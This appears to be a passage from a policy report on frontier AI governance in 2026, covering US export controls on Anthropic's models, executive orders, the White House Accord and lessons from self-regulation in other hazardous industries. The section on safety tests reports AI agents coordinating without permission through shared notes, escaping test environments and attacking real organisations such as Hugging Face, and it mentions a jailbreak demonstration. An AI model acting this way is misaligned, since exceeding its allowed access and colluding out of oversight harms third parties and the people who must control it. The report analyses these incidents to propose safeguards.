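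No law, including California's SB 53, required Anthropic to hold the model back, and no standards body had defined a limit for hacking skill. Anthropic therefore chose the limit, judged the test results and decided how to respond.

The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up sales for safety. Anthropic kept this level of capability off the open market for about nine weeks, until it released a successor with more safeguards. It is harder to say whether the caution was necessary, because outsiders had no agreed test to check it against. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. In an independent test, however, all eight open models tested could identify one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also attracts attention, so a published measure of the model's hacking skill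 would have helped Anthropic answer the suspicion that it was advertising. The decision also did not bind other developers, so a competitor with an equally capable model could have released it the same week.

Officials soon began to influence who could use the model. According to Lee, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April, though Anthropic extended access to more organisations in early June.

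### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced models on 21 May. The draft invited developers to share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, and expressly ruled out penalties, licences and preclearance. Lee reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, relayed Silicon Valley's objections by phone in the hours before the ceremony, and Trump cancelled the signing. Although participation would have been voluntary, Trump said the next morning that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

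Lee concluded on 29 May that federal AI safety regulation was on indefinite hold. Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which shortened the window to 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Like the draft, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

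The order's testing scheme covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets.

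On 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, went to a restricted group. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

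The directive was an export control. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country, so the directive could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded a licence for any foreign access and threatened civil and criminal penalties, without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

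Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same test to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. This is Anthropic's account, and Lutnick offered no evidence in the letter to compare it with.

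If officials feared misuse, restricting access by nationality was a poor safeguard, because American criminals would have kept their access. The rule makes more sense if officials feared a foreign government. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an alleged link to China, but the exact role of that link is unclear.

Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore some access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, writing that the company's efforts had yielded "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). He withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reports that Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos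 5* (2026) counts 18 days of restrictions, while De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts 19, probably because one count ends with the letter and the other with the return of access.

OpenAI had a similar experience without any public directive. It released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks, reportedly because the White House had pressed it to. De Mooy sees no legal basis for this, only government pressure and the developers' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

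### What happened to the government's testers

CAISI, the government office with the most experience of testing unreleased models, was in trouble while these decisions were being made in June. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional that month, former White House adviser Dean Ball writes that the centre had hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within a few days. Ball adds that the other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after the Mythos announcement and could not even communicate with other agencies.

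De Mooy adds that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. The order had already made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models to cover and given the civilian standards agency only a consulting role. An intelligence agency may well have better hackers, but it works in secret, so researchers outside government can't check its methods or reuse its tests, as they could with a public standard.

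The testing framework the order required was ready in early August, but the administration decided not to publish it. On 4 August officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to take part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reconstructed its terms from other reports and people familiar with the process. Developers would submit models nearly ready for launch, and a group of officials from several agencies would review them. During the review, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model, which would at least address the risk from models that a developer uses internally before release.

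The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. Nolan found that smaller companies were unsure whether this would help them. They would not have to wait for a review, but customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

### Unpublished licensing, or the only tool fast enough

Ball had predicted that the June order would become compulsory licensing in practice, and by the end of that month he thought he had been right. He argues that if officials fear a dangerous release but have no written definition of a safe one, nothing a company shows them can satisfy them, so they will refuse every request until somebody produces a standard. The essay carries a note that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests some connection with a company that the restrictions affected.

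He was too pessimistic about the refusals, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within weeks, before any standard existed. But the approvals were almost as uninformative as the restrictions, because no other developer could learn from them what it would have to show about its next model.

Delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months, before rivals catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four months, a 19-day suspension takes up about 16 per cent of it. Ball also argues that developers improve their safeguards by watching many people use a model, which they cannot do while it is off the market. His most political objection is that restricted access concentrates a powerful technology among the government and companies that are already powerful.

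Ball still accepts that officials were right to act on the danger. De Mooy also calls review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. One could argue that discretion was the only tool fast enough. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 came out, while even the quickest statutes and standards take months. A detailed test published in April would have covered the hacking skills of Mythos Preview but might have missed whatever alarmed officials in June. Ball thought that a standard issued in late June could be irrelevant by September.

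This argument justifies acting before there is a rule, but not staying silent afterwards. De Mooy points out that American export rules for encryption and computing hardware have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review and keeping the test classified. She compares the August framework with what a developer, a customer or a member of Congress would need to know.

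| Question | What was public in early August 2026 | De Mooy's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | Reportedly closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined | Publish the types of capability and the standard of proof |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days, with no stated consequence when time runs out | A fixed limit, after which the developer may release unless officials invoke a specific law |
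| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organisations, on unpublished criteria | Published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No published procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | The administration did not plan to publish the framework | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction |

The timing also weakens the claim that officials had no alternative. They had more than nine weeks between the Mythos announcement and the letter to Anthropic, long enough to publish at least a provisional threshold. Instead, Trump cancelled a voluntary scheme that carried no penalties, and 22 days later his Commerce Secretary threatened a company with prosecution. Ball blames people in and around the administration who spent the previous year playing down the danger. A draft order leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic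 risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". The episode supports Winter and Bullock's advice to prepare before a crisis, because a government that refuses to write modest rules in advance may later use harsher powers in a hurry.

People on both sides of the debate about regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook only the companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), call this kind of rule by informal negotiation "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable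 than a statute.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that a president could use such powers to punish a company for its opinions, for example by declaring a chatbot dangerous because he thinks it too "woke". It argues that a company cannot turn to the courts if the government never gives its reasons. That is a little overstated, since a company can still sue, though judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. According to Cato, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

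Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair process set out in statute. But Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic and privately shared with legislators, that set the bar for blocking a dangerous model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

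### When safety tests caused the damage

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to be doing a security test inside an isolated environment. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

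There had been warning signs for two months. In a conference talk that Nolan summarises, OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial results and divided up the work. Other developers and Britain's AISI soon disclosed incidents of their own.

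| Incident | What went wrong | Check that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents cooperated without permission and attacked a real company | Monitoring of communication between agents, with a rule for when to stop the test |
| Anthropic, four cases disclosed by September | Models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems | Inspection of the environment before each test |
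| Meta, August disclosure | An outside contractor, Irregular, misconfigured a test, and the model broke into another company's systems | The same inspection, with contractors included |
| AISI, July | Models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations | Limits on online activity, and live monitoring |

AISI attributed the 19 actions in the last row to a few connected behaviours and did not count them as separate incidents. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, but could not fully explain why they had moved from the test to real targets. AISI is a public body with a strong technical staff, so the incidents do not show that government testers are safer than companies.

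None of the main frontier standards would clearly have caught the OpenAI breach. The August framework did not yet exist, and it would have covered models close to launch, whereas the breach began while OpenAI was still evaluating an unreleased model. It would also have measured how well a model could hack, which does not show whether the model would attack anyone. SB 53 might not require a company to report a breach that injured nobody. The European code covers loss of control, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 might have shown who was responsible for the test environment, but not whether agents could get out of it.

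OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for a model at the "Critical" level, and the company first gave a model that label in September. Thresholds like this have a flaw because they depend on one model's measured skill, and hundreds of agents working together may do things that a test of a single agent would not predict.

Ordinary computer security practices are more useful here. Engineers have long separated risky systems from the internet, checked the separation before use and kept logs of attempts to cross it. Irregular, the contractor in Meta's case, said that incident and the ones Anthropic first disclosed involved the same kind of misconfiguration and were not escapes from a secure environment. A short checklist might have been enough, but the field had no rule requiring someone outside the team running the test to go through one.

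Safety standards could make this problem worse if they require more testing without specifying how to do it safely. If one cyber test in a hundred went wrong, for instance, running 400 tests a year instead of 100 would raise the expected number of accidents from one to four. A standard for dangerous capabilities therefore has to cover how laboratories run their tests as well as the models themselves.

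A duty to report incidents would help other developers correct the same fault, but only once the first developer has noticed it. Anthropic's first disclosure, on 30 July, concerned tests that went back to April. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from the known cases either, because they include only those that somebody detected and disclosed, and nobody has published the total number of tests.

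The breach did lead to action under existing law. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The firm expects the FTC to demand documents and testimony from executives. This may reveal what the companies knew, but a consumer protection agency is an odd choice to judge whether a test environment was secure. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors.

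### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and senior executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's new term for AI. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's language on unintended hacking to incidents three signatories had disclosed. Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates (Reuters, via CNA, 2026).

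| Commitment | Date | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
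| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | What the auditor tests, and who reads the results |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What follows if it finds a failure |

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This was a notable concession from companies in an industry that had helped to defeat a voluntary order in May, though it doesn't commit them to any particular law.

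The Cato Institute praises the Accord for letting companies adapt their controls as the technology changes. An audit may find a faulty process before it harms anyone, and companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If an accident happens anyway, the audit records could help a court decide whether the company was careless.

Cato also thinks the Accord may have more force than it seems to, because federal law prohibits deceptive business practices and the FTC can act against companies that break public promises. If a company falsely told customers that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC would have a fairly straightforward case. If the company had hired an auditor who did a superficial job, the case would be much harder, because nobody promised a thorough audit. The FTC also usually can't seek fines until it has obtained an order against a company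 and the company has violated it. And a company that openly withdrew from the Accord might not be deceiving anyone, so the law on deception does little to stop companies from withdrawing.

Cato mostly criticises the Accord for what it omits. A new developer that never signed would owe nothing under it, and small companies had no part in writing rules that courts might later treat as the industry's standard of care. The Accord requires "robust" controls, but no agency is assigned to decide whether controls meet that requirement. A company also doesn't know whether a favourable audit would protect it from a lawsuit, or from another export control like the one imposed on Anthropic. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

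The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October, might settle these questions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Ferguson, Michael and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Baker Botts says its task is to consider how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions. The duties of the department's task force include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

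Both bodies can pressure a company, but neither has a published standard to apply. Ferguson's position is also awkward because he leads the agency that might enforce the Accord and sits on a force that answers to the White House, which negotiated the Accord. A company in dispute with the president would have reason to doubt that the FTC was judging it only on its safety promises.

The December deadline for hiring an auditor may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already let outside evaluators in. It should matter more at xAI, which had done badly in the Future of Life Institute's index that summer. But all six companies have only four weeks from the December meeting to hire from a small pool of qualified organisations. The minimum standards are not due until a month after the auditors. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company's controls work as the company intends,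 but has no agreed minimum for judging whether they are adequate. Even in February the minimum will be internal, and each company may be free to set its own.

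## What self-regulation achieved in other hazardous industries

The auditors promised under the White House Accord have no common standard to apply, and three of the six companies that signed it plan to write one themselves. American brokers, nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and aircraft makers have all partly regulated themselves, with very different results.

### The plan for a standards authority

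Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, first proposed the plan in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. The industry would provide most of the money, because good staff and large-scale tests are expensive.

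The body would set benchmarks, and a model that scored high enough on them would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would share the model up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and other dangerous capabilities. Sharing would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would revise the tests about every three months and eventually write some that developers could not see in advance, so that they could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

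A threshold based on benchmark scores would probably have covered o1-mini, the small but capable model that California's vetoed bill would have missed. But Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and keep raising the threshold as capabilities improve. A model capable of attacking a hospital would be just as dangerous a year later, when it no longer counted as Frontier-class.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted independent experts to hold most of the seats on the watchdog's board and hoped it would be working before the end of the year. He described the administration's response as "very positive".

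On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks preceded Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

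Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce the standards. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays the report without having verified it. She adds that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

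The founders had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of the same report. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running it. The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by 4 December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from that week, found no new laws and "no real enforcement" since Amodei's September essay.

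Rivals distrust the founders' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many safety concerns are sincere but notes that cheaper competitors threaten the same companies' business. A self-regulator can therefore fail by being too lenient with its members or too hard on everyone else.

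### Brokers and the agency above them

FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires brokerages that serve the American public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines their records, and can fine them, expel them or bar individual brokers from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members.

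These powers have not eliminated misconduct among brokers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year.

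The study had no comparison group of brokers outside FINRA, so it can't establish how much misconduct FINRA prevents. But the research was possible only because FINRA makes individual disciplinary records public. The planned AI authority could also publish each member's incidents and test failures, which would help customers and insurers even if the authority never fined anyone.

FINRA has also missed serious fraud at the edge of its remit. Allen Stanford sold investors about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that the organisation's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff had doubted that they could act, because they were unsure whether the certificates counted as securities. An AI authority that tested only models ready for release would have a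 similar gap, because it would not cover internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

FINRA also depends on the SEC for its legal authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that a private body would be using government power without government supervision. A purely private AI authority would avoid that problem because it could only end a company's membership. The company could still sell its models, so expulsion would be a much weaker threat.

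### Nuclear operators and their shared risk

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it, although no law requires membership. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch the staff at work, examine records and grade the plant. The team includes employees from other companies' plants, who know from experience where operators take shortcuts.

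INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all its members, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know it. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a case study based on interviews and documents. The title refers to the fear that a second serious accident at any member's plant could turn the public against all of them.

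Insurance made much of that fear financial. After Three Mile Island, utilities set up a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident once damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. The share was small in 1979, but Congress raised it sharply in 1988, and it is now roughly $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

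Peer pressure still needed a regulator behind it. Rees describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little improvement. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment, and the owner's top executives soon left. The owner acted only when the NRC stopped it from selling the plant's electricity.

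Performance improved greatly in INPO's first two decades. In 1980 a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. It is uncertain how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC also imposed many new rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and no group of American reactors stayed outside INPO to provide a comparison. Both INPO's and the NRC's inspectors missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, until workers found it in 2002.

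Elon Musk has suggested that AI developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This resembles INPO's use of staff from other plants, but INPO's early members mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. An OpenAI engineer examining an unreleased Anthropic model could learn things very valuable to OpenAI. Independent evaluators such as METR would be more suitable, though they know less about a developer's daily work.

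### Chemical companies without sanctions

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. But for most of the next decade, the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies that fell short.

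Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 chemical plants belonging to some 1,500 companies, many of them outside the programme. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, using the toxicity-weighted releases that plants had to report by law. They then judged how clean each plant was for its kind by comparing its releases with this estimate. This let them compare how fast members and non-members improved.

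They found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. In some of their analyses, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, so the association could truthfully have advertised falling emissions. But the comparison suggests its members would have made at least as much progress without the programme.

Companies chose whether to join the programme, which makes the result less certain. Those that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their sector. King and Lenox allowed for such differences, but they could not observe all of them. Companies also reported their own releases, and members might have done so more honestly. A 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which tried to correct for companies' decision to join, still found that members' plants released about 16 per cent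 more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, reached a much more favourable conclusion. It estimated that membership lowered the number of accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The size of that effect depends on a statistical correction, but the difference between the two results is plausible, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution.

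Frontier AI poses risks both to its developers and to outsiders. A developer loses a valuable asset if someone steals its model weights, so a voluntary standard for weight security might work fairly well. When a customer uses a model to harm a stranger, the harm is more like pollution. Responsible Care gives little reason to expect that members would control such misuse unless the authority could punish them.

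### Aircraft makers that check their own designs

Amodei prefers a government agency to a self-regulatory organisation. Axios compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can refuse to approve an unsafe aircraft. But the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to examine designs and test results on its behalf, because it could not hire enough specialists to do all the work.

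Boeing's own employees did much of the safety checking for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in the design, and pilots' manuals did not describe it.

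An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software to assess it properly. Information about it was spread across several documents, which Boeing had not fully updated when the design changed. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were acting for the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the share of certification plans the FAA delegated to Boeing rose from about a third early in the project to nearly nine-tenths by late 2016.

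The House transportation committee spent eighteen months on its own investigation and collected some 600,000 pages of records. Its September 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. Boeing considered such a delay potentially catastrophic but did not tell the FAA about the result, even though some of Boeing's authorised employees knew of it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered had perceived undue pressure. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions.

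These inquiries show how one approval went wrong, but not how often delegation fails, because investigators rarely examine aircraft that never crashed. American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash while flying aircraft that manufacturers had helped to certify. Congress kept delegation in 2020 but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work.

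An AI regulator would probably also depend on developers' employees and paid assessors, because so few people can test a frontier model. It would need enough experts of its own to notice when a developer had changed a model after the last assessment or left an alarming result out of its report.

### Which conditions the planned authority would meet

Experience in the four industries suggests that self-regulation works better when companies can't avoid membership, violations have serious consequences, one company's accident hurts the others, a regulator can step in, and outsiders can measure the hazard. For each condition, the table compares the four industries with what is known about the planned AI authority.

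| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Boeing's delegated checks | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, by law | In practice, partly through insurance | No; companies could stay outside the trade association | Federal approval compulsory | No known way to compel anyone |
| Sanctions | Fines, bars and expulsion | Bad grades, higher premiums and peer pressure | None in practice | The FAA could refuse approval | Not announced |
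| Shared exposure to an accident | Limited | Strong | Moderate, after Bhopal | Weak | Partial |
| Regulator behind the body | The SEC | The NRC | Environmental regulators, but none supervised the programme | The FAA, which lacked vital information | None in the reported plan |
| Measurable hazard | Partly, through trading and disciplinary records | Largely, through shutdowns and inspections | Yes for emissions | Largely, through established engineering tests | Only for some capabilities |

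Four cases can't establish how much each of the five conditions matters, and the entries involve judgment, but the failures are still informative. Responsible Care dealt with a hazard that outsiders could measure, and a recent disaster had frightened its members, but neither made up for the lack of sanctions. Boeing's regulator could ground its aircraft, but that power was of little use while the regulator did not know what MCAS could do.

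The planned authority is weakest on membership. Its three founders are among the most important developers, but xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies could stay outside. Hassabis's original proposal would eventually have solved this by requiring models to pass a test before deployment in the United States, but only the government can impose that requirement. Even then, ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that market access was the only incentive he offered foreign developers to cooperate. Market access is a weak incentive for a developer that gives its model weights away. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trail the best closed American ones by just over four months. If the developers of open-weight models didn't join, a safeguard adopted by members might delay public access to a dangerous capability by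 only about that long.

Some people would also object to compulsory membership because of its fixed costs. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said of Amodei's latest plan for legislation that large companies could absorb these costs but the makers of many small, specialised models could not. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier addresses much of this objection, though it might also exempt a cheap specialised model that is unusually good at one dangerous task.

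The authority would find it difficult to sanction even willing members. It could use contracts, for instance by having each company deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if it broke the rules. But competitors that agree to punish one another may violate competition law, and Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that the leading developers can coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is "deeply suspicious" of such requests. His suspicion is reasonable, because agreements on safety could become agreements on release dates or prices. This would be less likely if a government agency supervised the authority's rules, as the SEC supervises FINRA's.

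AI developers are already exposed to some of the same risks. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, hoping to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios. An accident at one company could also bring strict legislation for all of them, which in theory makes voluntary restraint worthwhile. But AI developers don't share the costs of an accident as nuclear companies do, and customers who leave a careless developer may move to one of its rivals. The mutual insurer that Trout and colleagues suggest would bring AI closer to the nuclear model, especially if its premiums depended on inspections.

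The government might still have a role in enforcing the plan. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, described a possible arrangement in October that had not been adopted as policy. Outside auditors would report to company boards, while officials would keep the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action. Amodei, one of the authority's founders, doubts that voluntary measures are enough. He wrote on 30 November that the "only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted by Ya Libnan.

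### Where the comparison breaks down

FINRA can discipline almost any of its 3,000 firms without endangering itself. If the AI authority were funded equally by its three founders, it would lose a third of its income if one left in protest at a critical report. A small membership also has an advantage, because three companies can watch each other closely and agree on a rule quickly. To keep that advantage without depending on each member's goodwill, the founders could pay several years of funding in advance and give up the right to withdraw it.

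The older industries also had time to learn. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold between INPO-style inspections two years apart. Under Hassabis's three-month schedule, it would grow by about 70 per cent between updates. Quarterly updates are therefore a sensible response to AI's speed, but they would require far more evaluators per company than nuclear inspection does, and some tests would take longer than three months to develop.

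Measurement is probably the greatest difficulty. INPO could count unplanned shutdowns, and King and Lenox could add up toxic releases, but nobody has an equivalent number for how dangerous a frontier model is. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear rules about who makes the final decision. According to Prothom Alo, the authority's founders intend to turn their existing commitments into specific, testable standards. They could do this without any power to punish, and a regulator or court could later use the results. But they would first have to invent much of the measurement for loss of control over a model, and a number chosen mainly because it was easy to measure could make a dangerous model look safe.

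## Whether international standards can stand in for national law

Neither ISO nor the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could make Meta or DeepSeek follow its standards. But an international standard can bind a company whose own government will not legislate if someone else with power over the company, such as a foreign regulator, a large customer, an insurer or a court, adopts it. Trade rules can also help, though less directly.

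### How a standard becomes an obligation

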